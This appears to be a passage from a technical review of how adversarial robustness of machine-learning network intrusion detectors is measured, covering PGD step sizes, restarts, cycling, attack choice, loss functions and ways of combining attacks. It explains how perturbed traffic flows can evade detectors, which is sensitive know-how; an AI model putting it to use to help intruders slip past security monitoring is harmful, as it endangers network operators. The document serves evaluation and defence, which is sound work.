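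Perturbing every flow by the same distance hinders an attack more when the attack needs many flows. On the z-score scale above, ε = 0.1 permitted three extra seconds per connection. That delay hardly matters to an intruder making a single login attempt, but it would add about 55 hours to a scan that probes all 65,536 TCP ports of a machine one after another. Probing in parallel shortens this, but the number of simultaneous connections may then give the scan away.

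Few attacks on tabular data work with costs of this kind. Ben-Tov and colleagues list nine earlier attacks in a table. Four limit the number of changed features, two use $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ distances, two weight features by their importance, and only the attack by Kireev and colleagues counts money. Ben-Tov and colleagues point out that someone has to set those prices by hand for each application. Their automatic substitute limits each feature's change to a fraction of that feature's range, by default one thirtieth, and then tries to reduce the number of features changed. It does this by running the attack, freezing the feature that contributed least, and repeating until it can make no further progress.

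They tested this on phishing pages, bank customers and census incomes, but not on network traffic. Counting the changed features is sensible, since each may require a different kind of work from the attacker. But the limit on size again relies on min-max scaling. One thirtieth of the 120-second range is four seconds, and the method would count those four seconds as the same effort for the single login and for each of the 65,536 probes.

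## Iterations, step size and restarts

After choosing a norm, a scale and a budget, researchers must still decide where PGD starts its search, how large each step is, how many steps it takes, how to bring back a flow that has left the box, and which point on the path counts as the result. Papers often include the number of steps in the attack's name, as in "PGD-20", but that number means little without the step size.

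### How far the search can travel

One PGD step moves a feature by at most the step size α, so K steps move it at most Kα from its starting point. If PGD starts at the original flow and this total step length, Kα, is smaller than ε, the attack can't reach the outer part of the box, regardless of the model.

Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1. Under a budget of 0.3, this attack leaves at least two thirds of the budget unused, and the projection never changes the perturbation. The attack therefore follows the same path as it would under a budget of 0.1 and gives the same accuracy. As ε increases, accuracy under this attack can fall until ε = 0.1 and is constant after that. The value at 0.3 is still a valid upper bound on $R(0.3)$, but the attack has not tested any feature changes larger than 0.1.

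The total step length divided by ε shows how much room the search has to recover from wrong steps. At a ratio of 1, a feature reaches its limit only if every step goes the same way. Suppose the attack takes ten steps of ε/10, and the first three move a feature in the wrong direction because the slopes near the original flow are misleading. The remaining seven steps bring the feature only to 0.4ε. Raj and colleagues take 40 steps of ε/4, a ratio of 10. Three wrong steps would carry the feature to −0.75ε, but seven more would bring it to the opposite limit, with 30 steps left.

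Very large steps have a different drawback. If α is at least 2ε, every step moves each feature with a non-zero slope to one of its two limits, so PGD jumps between corners and never tests the points between them. However, if PGD starts at the original flow and α is at least ε, its first step, after clipping, is the FGSM step. If the researcher also counts the attack as successful when any point on the path fools the detector, PGD can't do worse than FGSM on any flow. A paper that reports less damage from PGD than from FGSM must therefore have used a smaller step, a random start or a different rule for choosing the result, and one of these weakened the attack.

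### A PGD attack that looked weaker than FGSM

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, investigated such a case in their own earlier work. They had trained a small neural network, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, on a dataset of phishing web addresses and again on UNSW-NB15, a standard dataset of network traffic. They z-scored the features and attacked both networks with budgets up to 0.30. Their summary figure, the Robustness Index, is the average accuracy over that range:

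$$RI = \frac{1}{0.3}\int_0^{0.3} A(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon$$

A stronger attack gives a lower index. FGSM gave a lower index than PGD on both the phishing data (0.610 versus 0.725) and UNSW-NB15 (0.692 versus 0.733). Reviewers found this odd, since PGD is meant to be a refinement of FGSM.

Rajhans and Khawarev then ran PGD with ten steps at five step sizes. They measured accuracy at ten evenly spaced budgets from 0 to 0.30. The table shows their results for UNSW-NB15, along with the total step length and how many of the nine non-zero budgets it covers in full.

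| Step size | Total step length | Budgets within reach | Robustness Index under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 of 9 | 0.776 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 3 of 9 | 0.761 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 6 of 9 | 0.724 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 9 of 9 | 0.679 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 9 of 9 | 0.674 |

FGSM gave 0.713 in the same experiment. PGD is the weaker attack at a step size of 0.02 and the stronger one at 0.05, and between these two sizes the total step length passes the largest budget. On the phishing data, PGD also grew stronger with every increase in step size and overtook FGSM from 0.05 upward. Its index there went from as high as 0.819 to as low as 0.651, against 0.677 for FGSM. (The FGSM values differ from the earlier ones because, according to Rajhans and Khawarev, the two experiments used different samples of the test data.)

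The experiment is good, but Rajhans and Khawarev's explanation of it is wrong. Ten PGD steps of 0.01 add up to only 0.10, so PGD falls short of the boundary at large budgets such as 0.30. At a budget of 0.033, clipping puts a feature that keeps moving in one direction on the boundary at its fourth step. Rajhans and Khawarev instead attribute the effect to z-scoring. They argue that at a small budget such as 0.033 the projection keeps clipping PGD's steps, so the attack never reaches the boundary to which FGSM jumps directly, and that at 0.30 the ten steps add up to the full budget and PGD recovers.

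Z-scoring can't be the cause, because all five rows of the table use z-scored features and PGD does more damage than FGSM in two of them. Raj and colleagues z-score their features too, and with a ratio of 10 their PGD did more damage than FGSM to both networks at every budget. The ratio also doesn't depend on the units of the features. Ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.1, which falls equally short of a budget of 0.3 whether the features are z-scored or run from 0 to 1.

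A rough calculation suggests that PGD's limited total step length explains nearly all of its apparent weakness. The calculation assumes that accuracy under FGSM falls linearly as ε grows, and that PGD does exactly as much damage as FGSM up to its total step length and no more beyond it. The FGSM index and the index for the smallest step size determine the line, which predicts an index of 0.753 for steps of 0.01 and 0.723 for steps of 0.02. The measured values are 0.761 and 0.724. For the two largest step sizes, the line predicts the FGSM value of 0.713. The measured values are lower by 0.034 and 0.039, presumably because PGD recomputes the slopes at each step. The fit is only a rough guide, because the line implies 80% accuracy before any attack, whereas Rajhans and Khawarev report 77.4% for this network, and their results come from a single trained network per dataset.

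They recommend setting the step size to ε divided by the number of steps, separately for each budget. The attack can then move a total distance of exactly ε, which is just enough for a search that starts at the original flow and never takes a wrong step. At ε = 0.30, this triples the reach of their default attack. At ε = 0.033, it cuts the reach from three times ε to ε, which weakens the attack by removing its spare distance.

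### Random starts and restarts

Many versions of PGD start from a random point in the box, because the slopes at the original flow may lead to a poor local maximum of the loss and a different start may lead to a better one. But a random start also uses up some of the total step length, because about half the features begin on the wrong side of their original values.

A linear detector makes this cost easy to calculate, because at every step PGD moves each feature with a non-zero weight in the same direction as FGSM. Measure the feature's position in that direction, so that FGSM takes it from 0 to ε. A random start puts it at $u$, drawn evenly from −ε to ε. With K steps of ε/K, PGD then adds ε in total and clips the result, so the feature ends at

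$$\min(u + \epsilon,\; \epsilon)$$

If $u$ is positive, which happens half the time, the feature ends at ε. If $u$ is negative, it ends somewhere between 0 and ε, on average at ε/2. The overall average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = 0.75\,\epsilon$$

So on average this version of PGD moves the score only three quarters as far as FGSM, on a model for which FGSM is already the best possible attack. This average doesn't depend on the number of steps, so a thousand steps of ε/1000 do no better than ten steps of ε/10.

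For a total step length of λε, with λ between 0 and 2, the same reasoning gives an average movement of

$$\left(1 - \frac{(2-\lambda)^2}{4}\right)\epsilon$$

At λ = 1.5 this is 0.94ε, and at λ = 2 it is ε. The box is 2ε wide, so a total step length of 2ε is enough to cross it from any starting point.

For the earlier detector with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, FGSM at ε = 0.12 lowered the malicious flow's score from 0.35 to −0.07, enough to evade detection. With the same ε, PGD with a random start and a ratio of 1 lowers the score only to 0.035 on average, which is above the alarm threshold of zero. The outcome depends on the random start, and each run has about a 44% chance of evading detection.

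Restarts raise that chance. The researcher runs PGD several times from different random starting points and counts the flow as evading detection if any run fools the detector. With a success chance of $p$ per run, $r$ independent runs succeed at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^r$. For this flow, that is 82% with three runs and 99.7% with ten. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a study of PGD on small image classifiers, combines three restarts in this way, keeping the worst outcome for each image. Averaging the accuracy of the three runs instead would still give a 44% evasion rate for flows like this one, and the extra runs would only make that underestimate more precise. Picking the single run with the lowest overall accuracy isn't much better, since different flows evade detection in different runs.

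Restarts compensate much less for a short total step length when there are many features. With 30 weights of equal size, lucky and unlucky starting points for individual features largely cancel out, and about 95% of runs move the score between 0.63 and 0.87 times as far as FGSM. The best of ten restarts would typically reach about 0.84. Doubling the step size would reach 1.0 in a single run, with a tenth of the computation. Restarts are useful for finding separate maxima on a curved loss surface, but only if each run can cross the box.

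### Settings in published detector studies

The next table gives the ratio of total step length to ε in four detector studies.

| Study | Starting point | Steps and step size | Total step length / ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues | Original flow | 40 of ε/4 | 10 |
| Rajhans and Khawarev, default | Original flow | 10 of 0.01, ε from 0.033 to 0.30 | 3 down to 0.33 |
| *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, formula | Random | K of ε/K | 1 |
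| *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, listed settings | Random | 10 of 0.01, ε = 0.3 | 0.33 |
| *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* | Original flow once, then random | 50 of ε/50, in the $L_2$ norm | 1 |

The ratios of step size to ε differ by a factor of 30. Defining the step size as a fraction of ε keeps the ratio constant, as in the tests by Raj and colleagues. A fixed step size makes the attack relatively weaker as the budget grows, which flattens the accuracy curve at the large budgets where a detector should perform worst.

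*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* has two rows because its description and settings give different step sizes. The description gives ε/K as the usual step size, which would be 0.03 for ten steps at ε = 0.3, but the settings list 0.01. The settings also don't distinguish the attack used in training from the one used in testing. If the tests used steps of 0.01, PGD would move the features of a linear detector by an average of only 0.31ε by the formula above, compared with ε for FGSM.

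Its results partly fit that reading. The study proposes a training method called LARAR, which penalises a network when an attack shifts the outputs of its hidden layers. A detector trained this way scored 31.5% under FGSM and 33.2% under PGD, while one trained with an existing form of adversarial training scored 27.0% and 28.7%. PGD, supposedly the stronger attack, did less damage in both cases. But it did more damage than FGSM to a network with no defence, as is usual, with scores of 8.9% under PGD and 12.5% under FGSM, so short reach can't fully explain the results. FGSM may have stepped past the undefended network's nearest errors, as in the curved example earlier. Whatever the reason, the FGSM result gives a tighter bound for LARAR than the PGD result does, because it puts robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 at no more than 31.5%. Counting every flow that fell to either attack would lower the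 bound further, unless every flow that fell to PGD also fell to FGSM.

The ratio of 1 in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations* matters less, because PGD is only one component of its attack. The method looks for a single change that works on as many malicious flows as possible. For each flow that the current change fails on, it runs PGD ten times and uses the results to choose a direction for the next update. Nine of the runs vary the step size and step count by up to 10%. A PGD run that stops short gives a poorer candidate, but the other nine runs and later updates can compensate. The study also varied the step size of the outer updates from ε down to ε/20, and found that the best size differed between attack methods.

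### When fixed steps go in circles

Even with ample reach, a search with a fixed step size can get stuck and give a poor result. The curved detector from earlier gives a malicious flow a score of $0.2 - 10u + 100u^2$ when the attacker raises one feature by $u$. With a budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.04, the first step reaches $u = 0.04$, where the score is −0.04 and the flow evades detection. The slope is still negative, so PGD takes another step to $u = 0.08$, where the score is 0.04 and the detector flags the flow. The slope is now positive, so the third step returns to $u = 0.04$, and the search alternates between these two points from then on.

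If the researcher checks only the last point, the result depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. The flow evades detection after nine steps, is detected after ten, and evades detection again after eleven. A researcher who checks every point on the path would count the flow as evading detection from the first step. This check is legitimate because every point on the path is inside the box, and it adds almost no computation because PGD already runs the model at every step.

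Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that three widely used attack libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, don't check for success during a PGD run. They are concerned about wasted computing time, but the omission also means that the result depends only on the final point. This probably changes little on most inputs, because PGD generally raises the loss as it runs. The risk of missing an earlier success is greatest with large steps.

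Doldo and colleagues studied loops like this in image classifiers. They took twelve models trained to resist attacks and ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps of ε/4 on each image, starting from the original. Each step depends only on the current point, so once PGD returns to a point it has already visited, it repeats the same loop forever. They therefore stopped at the first repeat and counted the image as correctly classified. This gave exactly the same accuracy as the full 1,000 steps and saved about 90% or more of the steps on eight of the twelve models. On those eight, PGD had entered a loop within 33 to 88 steps, depending on the model, for half of the surviving images. Stopping early saved a little over 40% of the steps on two other models, but less than 2% on the last two, because PGD rarely returned to an earlier point on them.

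The loops they found were on the surface of the box, not inside it as in the one-feature example. In a typical loop, the loss keeps rising beyond the box, so PGD repeatedly pushes one feature past its limit and the projection brings it back. Another feature has its best value between two reachable positions, so it steps back and forth across that value. Loops of four or more points were more common on CIFAR images than on the much larger ImageNet images. Flow records have far fewer dimensions than either, and none of the detector studies above reports how often PGD cycles on them.

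Once PGD enters a loop, it only revisits the same points, but the box may still contain an input that the model misclassifies. A smaller step size or a new starting point could find it. Doldo and colleagues tested new starting points on seven CIFAR models by jumping to a random point whenever a loop began, within a total of 500 steps. This lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points compared with stopping at the loop. Restarts therefore found few additional mistakes on these models, although a different kind of attack might have found more.

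Step-size schedules deal with loops by shrinking the step. The best known is Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. It begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole box, and adds momentum, so that each move partly continues the last one. At preset checkpoints it halves the step size if too few of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best point it has found. On the curved detector above, a few halvings would bring the search close to the minimum at $u = 0.05$. With this schedule, the researcher also doesn't have to choose a step size, the choice that caused the trouble in Rajhans and Khawarev's experiment.

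Auto-PGD isn't always stronger than plain PGD. Doldo and colleagues compared an existing implementation of Auto-PGD, with 500 steps and five random restarts, against plain PGD with fixed steps of ε/4 on the same seven CIFAR models. The fixed steps gave lower accuracy on five models, by between 0.2 and 11.5 points. Auto-PGD gave lower accuracy on the other two, by 0.5 and 1.2 points. Gaps as large as 11 points in favour of the simpler method are surprising, because the fixed-step results on all the CIFAR models came within 7 points of those from an ensemble of attacks that needs much more computation. The gaps may be due more to how the implementation was set up than to the use of a step-size schedule. For someone testing a detector, it is safer to assume that neither attack is always stronger and to count a flow as evading detection if either attack succeeds on it.

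### Accuracy against the number of steps

A researcher can check whether PGD has run for long enough by plotting accuracy against the number of steps. One long run gives the whole curve if the researcher records the first step at which the detector mislabels each flow. Accuracy after K steps is then the share of flows that the detector labelled correctly before the attack and at every step up to K. This curve never rises, and it levels off once further steps cause no new mistakes.

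The step size has to stay the same along the curve. If it shrinks as ε/K, each value of K starts a different search with the same total step length. On the linear detector with random starts, the average movement would then be 0.75ε at every K, and the flat line would look like convergence although a quarter of the possible movement was missing. Even with a fixed step size, a curve that has levelled off shows only that this particular search has stopped improving. Repeating the search with half the step size, or from other starting points, tests whether the level depends on those choices.

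Durgule recorded the step at which each image first failed for three networks that classify Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The attack took 20 steps of ε/4 from a random start, for a total step length of 5ε, with ε = 0.1 on pixel values from 0 to 1. For the network with ordinary training, failures were concentrated at the first step. For the network adversarially trained at ε = 0.1, some images failed early and others lasted many steps. Most images survived all 20 steps on the third network, which was adversarially trained at ε = 0.2.

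This suggests that a short run favours the hardened model. Five steps would find nearly all of the first network's failures but miss some of the second's, so the measured gap between them would be too wide. Doldo and colleagues found a similar spread within single models. Among the images on which PGD eventually succeeded, the median number of steps needed was two or three for all twelve models, but they note that some images can take thousands. As steps are added, the accuracy of such a model drops steeply at first and then declines slowly over a long range.

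Durgule judged 20 steps to be enough because the average loss had levelled off by then. A level accuracy curve would be stronger evidence, since the average loss can look steady while a few images are still approaching the decision boundary. Durgule also warns against inferring robustness from loss curves, because the two hardened networks ended with similar average losses (0.388 and 0.440) although their accuracy differed by 60 points. However, the losses come from attacks at ε = 0.1 and the accuracy gap from attacks at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the two networks scored 73.0% and 75.3%, so similar losses are expected.

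No comparable curve exists for the detectors. Raj and colleagues report PGD at 40 steps, while *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* uses ten, as do Rajhans and Khawarev. None of the three varies only the number of steps. The closest substitute is Rajhans and Khawarev's experiment, in which raising the step size from 0.05 to 0.10 lowered the index by only 0.005. This suggests that their attack was near its limit on UNSW-NB15, at least for ten steps from that starting point.

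Without the missing curve, it is unclear why the CNN tested by Raj and colleagues, which had no adversarial training, still labelled 28.7% of flows correctly after 40 PGD steps at ε = 0.1. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD often drives the accuracy of undefended image classifiers close to zero within a few steps. The flows still labelled correctly may be far from any decision boundary, which is plausible for traffic as distinctive as a port scan. Alternatively, PGD may have stalled on them, in which case more starting points or smaller steps would lower the CNN's accuracy.

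Checking this would not take much computation. Running 1,000 steps on all 246,283 test flows takes about 246 million gradient computations, roughly five times as many as the longest training run that Raj and colleagues allowed (50 passes over 985,128 flows, before they added extra copies of the rarer classes). A random sample of 10,000 test flows would need at most 10 million, or fewer if each run stopped at its first success, and would have a sampling error of about half a percentage point.

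## The choice of attack

FGSM and PGD both search for the highest loss within a fixed perturbation budget. Other attacks search for the smallest change that fools the detector, or alter as few features as possible. Some attacks work without the detector's gradients. Their success rates measure different things, so the same detector can look strong or weak depending on the attack.

### What each attack searches for

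The Carlini-Wagner attack, published in 2017, has no fixed budget. In its best-known form it searches for the smallest successful change by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot g(x+\delta)$$

where $g$ is positive while the model still labels the flow correctly and zero once it doesn't. A large constant $c$ favours success over a short distance, and a small $c$ does the opposite. The attack tries several values of $c$ and keeps the shortest change that worked.

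DeepFool, from 2016, has the same aim but usually needs less computation. It treats the model as linear around the current point, calculates the shortest step to that linear model's decision boundary, takes it, and repeats until the label changes. On the linear detector from earlier, with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and a score of 0.35, a single step slightly longer than 0.15 is enough.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), also from 2016, is designed to change few features. It uses the slopes of the class scores to find the features whose change would most favour the wrong class over the right one, moves those features by a set amount, and recalculates the slopes. It may change only three of 80 features, but each by a large amount.

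All of these attacks need gradients, and an intruder rarely has access to the detector's. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, uses its gradients to alter the flows, and sends them to the real detector, hoping that both models make the same mistakes.

A query-based attack submits altered flows to the detector and uses the outputs to guide further changes. ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) uses the detector's score, estimating the slope for each feature from the difference between the scores of two nearby inputs. SimBA also uses the score, but only to check whether changing a feature lowers it. HopSkipJump uses only the label. It starts from a point that the detector already misclassifies and moves it towards the original flow while keeping it misclassified.

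### Success rates need a distance limit

With no limit on distance, an attack that searches for the smallest successful change should nearly always succeed, because it can move a malicious flow as far as necessary for the detector to classify it as benign, so its success rate shows little about the detector.

The two detectors compared earlier on five flows show the problem. Every flow had some change that fooled each detector, but at a budget of 0.1, detector A withstood all changes on 60% of the flows and detector B on 20%. Suppose both attacks are perfect and use the same norm. A Carlini-Wagner attack then succeeds on 100% of the flows against both detectors, while PGD at ε = 0.1 succeeds on 40% against A and 80% against B. Both attacks did as well as any attack could, so the gap between 100% and 40% on A does not show that Carlini-Wagner is the stronger attack.

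A researcher can make the rates comparable by counting only the Carlini-Wagner successes within 0.1 of the original flow, which gives 40% and 80% again. The recorded distances also give the whole robustness curve, so a smallest-change attack can be more informative than PGD if the paper reports the distances.

The attack's norm also has to match the budget's. For the linear detector above, the smallest evasion in the $L_2$ norm moves the three features by about −0.133, 0.067 and −0.033. The first movement is too large for an $L_\infty$ box with ε = 0.11, but moving all three features by slightly more than 0.1 also evades the detector and stays inside the box. Discarding the $L_2$ solutions that fall outside the box gives a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but it wrongly counts flows like this one as robust.

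### Five attacks on two detectors

Zaro's experiments show how much the choice of attack affects detection when the detector and the perturbation budget stay fixed. The next table gives the share of malicious flows that two neural detectors still flag, with alarm thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Attack | Flows per run | 1D-CNN, ε = 0.2 | 1D-CNN, ε = 0.5 | FT-Transformer, ε = 0.2 | FT-Transformer, ε = 0.5 |
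|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 14,642 | 99.9% | 96.7% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| FGSM, transferred | 14,642 | 99.7% | 78.9% | 99.6% | 97.3% |
| PGD, transferred | 14,642 | 99.7% | 75.8% | 99.7% | 97.4% |
| PGD, white-box | 14,642 | 97.0% | 22.0% | 98.7% | 82.4% |
| SimBA (queries) | 2,253 | 90.9% | 18.7% | 94.6% | 66.7% |

The random-sign test is a control that moves each of the 42 modifiable features up or down by ε at random. Zaro computed the transferred attacks on a separately trained fully connected network. Both versions of PGD take ten steps. SimBA goes through the modifiable features twice and tries at most two changes to each feature per pass, so it makes at most 168 trial changes per flow.

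At ε = 0.5 the 1D-CNN detects between 18.7% and 96.7% of the flows, depending on the attack. Access to its gradients accounts for most of that range. Replacing FGSM with PGD on the substitute lowers detection by only 3.1 points, but running PGD on the 1D-CNN itself lowers it by a further 53.8 points. Under transferred attacks alone, the FT-Transformer detects 97% of the flows, about 1.5 points less than under random noise, but the query search shows that at least a third of those flows can evade it.

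The FT-Transformer leads the 1D-CNN under all five attacks at this budget, but its lead ranges from 2 points under random signs to 60 under white-box PGD. A reader deciding whether the better detector is worth extra cost would reach a different conclusion from each row.

The last row needs more caution, because SimBA ran on fewer flows and probably on a different mix. The full test set has 5,000 flows each from two families of denial-of-service attack, 2,309 port scans, 2,080 brute-force attempts, 221 botnet flows and 32 web attacks. A cap of 500 flows per family would give exactly 2,253 flows and raise the share of botnet and web attacks from 1.7% to 11.2%. Zaro found the neural detectors least robust on those two families. If the 1D-CNN missed all of these flows, the new mix alone could lower its detection by more than nine points. That is larger than SimBA's advantage over white-box PGD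 on the 1D-CNN, which is 6.1 points at ε = 0.2 and 3.3 at ε = 0.5.

The results also vary between training runs. At ε = 0.5 the 95% confidence intervals for the 1D-CNN are 22.0 ± 9.4 for PGD and 18.7 ± 12.7 for SimBA, so the order of those two attacks is uncertain. The gap between transferred and white-box PGD is far too large to be explained by this variation. Running white-box PGD on SimBA's 2,253 flows would show whether PGD or SimBA is stronger. If SimBA's query search were still stronger, there would be reason to suspect a problem with the gradient attack.

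### How much depends on the substitute

A transferred attack can fail because the detector is robust or because the substitute model approximated it poorly. Zaro's white-box results distinguish between these explanations for the neural detectors, but many studies have only the transferred result.

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* tests fifteen detectors with eight attacks, all computed on one substitute, a neural network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. PGD, FGSM and DeepFool transferred best, with median success rates between 82% and 88% across the detectors. HopSkipJump averaged 53% and the $L_2$ version of Carlini-Wagner 47%, while JSMA and the $L_\infty$ version of Carlini-Wagner had the lowest medians.

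The study gives no ε and doesn't report how far each attack moved the flows, so this ranking doesn't compare the attacks at equal budgets. Carlini-Wagner may transfer badly because it stops once it crosses the substitute's boundary, and the target's boundary may lie further out. But DeepFool also stops there, and it transferred about as well as PGD. Without the distances, we can't tell whether DeepFool found better directions or made larger changes.

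The substitute is also one of the fifteen detectors, so the comparison mixes one white-box result with fourteen transferred ones. The study reports detection over altered and unaltered malicious flows together, but its sample sizes make it possible to separate them. The substitute detected about 18% of the altered flows. Another neural network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, detected about 68%, although the two were almost equal on unaltered malicious flows (92% and 91%). Much of that 50-point gap may be due to which network supplied the gradients. A random forest that wasn't the substitute also detected only about 29%, so the source of the gradients can't explain the whole gap.

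Neither this study nor Zaro's varies the substitute, so their transferred results show that the target matters a great deal but don't measure the substitute's effect. Measuring it would require repeating the attack with several substitutes against the same targets. If the two neural networks had swapped roles, the one that scored 68% might well have come last. A tester who has to rely on transfer can reduce the problem by attacking several substitutes and counting a flow as evading detection if any of the resulting versions gets past the target.

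### The loss function

An attack that uses the right model's gradients can still fail if it follows a poorly chosen loss. Suppose a detector converts a score $z$ into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ that a flow is malicious. For a malicious flow, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, and its slope with respect to $z$ is $-(1-p)$. The slope is about $-0.12$ at $z = 2$ and about $-2 \times 10^{-9}$ at $z = 20$, where single-precision arithmetic rounds $p$ to exactly 1. Software that calculates the slope from the rounded $p$ then gets zero.

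FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the slopes, so a tiny slope does no harm, but a slope of exactly zero has no sign to follow and leaves the flow unchanged. The test then counts the flow as robust because the detector was very confident, which is no evidence that it classifies nearby flows correctly. Lowering $z$ directly avoids the problem, since the slope of $z$ with respect to itself is always 1.

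For detectors with several classes, Croce and Hein proposed a loss that subtracts the highest score among the wrong classes from the score of the correct class and divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect on this loss, so inflated scores can't hide a model's errors. The loss needs at least three classes, so it doesn't work for a detector with only the labels benign and malicious.

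The loss should also match the attacker's goal. On a twelve-class detector like the CNN of Raj and colleagues, ordinary cross-entropy rises when a port scan begins to look like a brute-force attack. PGD may therefore only change the label from one attack to another, in which case the detector still raises an alarm. An attacker who wants no alarm should raise the benign score relative to the highest of the eleven attack scores, which can lead PGD to a different point in the same perturbation box.

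Attacks that stop at the decision boundary can also appear to fail because they stop too early. Suppose a detector needs an alarm threshold of $p = 0.02$ to reach the chosen false-positive rate. DeepFool in its usual form stops when $p$ falls just below 0.5, so the detector still flags the flow, although a slightly longer step might have evaded it. The attack has to target the threshold that the detector actually uses.

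### Counting flow by flow

No single attack is always the strongest, so researchers often run several. How they combine the results matters as much as the choice of attacks.

Suppose a detector labels ten flows correctly before any attack. One attack fools it on flows 1, 2 and 3, and another on flows 3, 4 and 5. A table that lists the attacks separately would show 70% accuracy for each, but the detector withstands both attacks on only 50% of the flows. An attacker can use whichever attack works on a given flow, so 50% is the better estimate of robust accuracy.

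Written for $K$ attacks $a_1, \dots, a_K$, the combined score is

$$A_{\text{all}}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{k}\, \mathbf{1}\left[f(a_k(x_i)) = y_i\right]$$

A flow counts as correct only if every attack fails on it, so adding a weak attack can't raise the measured accuracy. As long as all the attacks stay inside the box, that accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy, at least as tight as the bound from any one of them.

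The combined score can't be calculated from the separate scores alone. If two attacks leave shares $A_1$ and $A_2$ of flows correctly classified, the share correctly classified under both lies between $A_1 + A_2 - 1$ (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of $A_1$ and $A_2$. If both scores are 70%, the combined score can be anywhere from 40%, when the attacks succeed on different flows, to 70%, when they succeed on the same ones.

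Zaro reports the lowest detection rate across all the attacks as the worst case, and correctly describes it as the worst among the attacks tried. The rate could be lower if a flow counted as detected only when it was detected under every attack. For the FT-Transformer at ε = 0.5, 82.4% of flows were detected under white-box PGD and 66.7% under SimBA. If both rates held for the same set of flows, between 49.1% and 66.7% of them would be detected under both attacks.

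Averaging over attacks can hide one that works well. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* proposes a defence that combines adversarial training with an ensemble of models, and reports an average attack success rate of 3%. Seven of the eight attacks never succeeded against the defence, but ZOO succeeded on 27% of its flows, which averages to about 3% over the eight. Adding eight more attacks that never succeed would halve the average without making the defence any stronger. An attacker who knew these results would use ZOO every time, so the evasion rate is at least 27%.

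*CARE* (2024), a framework for testing robustness in security applications, includes another way to combine attacks, an "average ensemble" that takes a weighted average of their perturbations. The resulting attack can be weaker than the attacks it combines. For example, if one attack evades detection by raising a feature by 0.1 and another by lowering it by 0.1, their equally weighted average leaves the flow unchanged, and the detector catches it.

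### From AutoAttack to suites for tabular data

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced with Auto-PGD in 2020, is the best-known suite that counts an input as broken if any of its attacks succeeds. It runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss and again with Croce and Hein's own loss, then FAB, which searches for the smallest successful change, and finally Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's scores. The attacks differ by design, so if a flat cross-entropy loss stops the first, the second follows a different loss and Square Attack needs no gradients.

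However, AutoAttack was built for images. Square Attack, one of its attacks, changes square patches of neighbouring pixels, but the columns of a flow record have no spatial arrangement. The suite also doesn't enforce relationships between features, so it may return a flow whose mean packet size exceeds its maximum.

Four attacks are also a small sample of the possible attacks. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, 2022) splits existing attacks into two kinds of component, roughly the function an attack optimizes and how it changes the input. Recombining these components gave 576 attacks, 568 of them previously unexplored. The study tests them on seven datasets, under three threat models that account for the amount of computation an attack uses, and compares each with a theoretical upper limit on attack performance, the "Pareto Ensemble Attack". Which attacks did well depended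 strongly on the domain, the robustness of the model and the threat model. A suite of attacks that works well on photographs may therefore be a poor choice for network traffic.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, built a suite for tabular data from two attacks. The first, CAPGD, is related to Auto-PGD and shrinks its steps in a similar way. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point. Its loss subtracts a penalty for every rule that the altered record breaks, and after each step it recalculates the features that depend on others. The second, MOEVA, is a genetic algorithm that combines and mutates a population of altered records, favouring those that are misclassified, close to the original and consistent with the rules. The suite runs MOEVA, which is slower, only on records for which CAPGD failed, and it counts a record as robust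 if both attacks fail.

One of Simonetto and colleagues' four datasets, CTU-13, contains botnet traffic. Each of its 198,128 records summarises traffic by port in 756 features. The attacker can change 432 of these, subject to 360 rules, such as one that forbids reducing the number of connections. Simonetto and colleagues attacked only botnet records that the model had detected, with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. The table gives the share of botnet records that five neural architectures detect.

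| Architecture | No attack | CAPGD (gradients) | MOEVA (search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |

CAPGD, the gradient attack, did not make any of the five models misclassify a single additional record. MOEVA, the genetic search, evaded TabNet every time. A study that used only CAPGD would have found all five models robust and ranked TabNet second. The full suite gives the same figures as MOEVA here because CAPGD contributed nothing.

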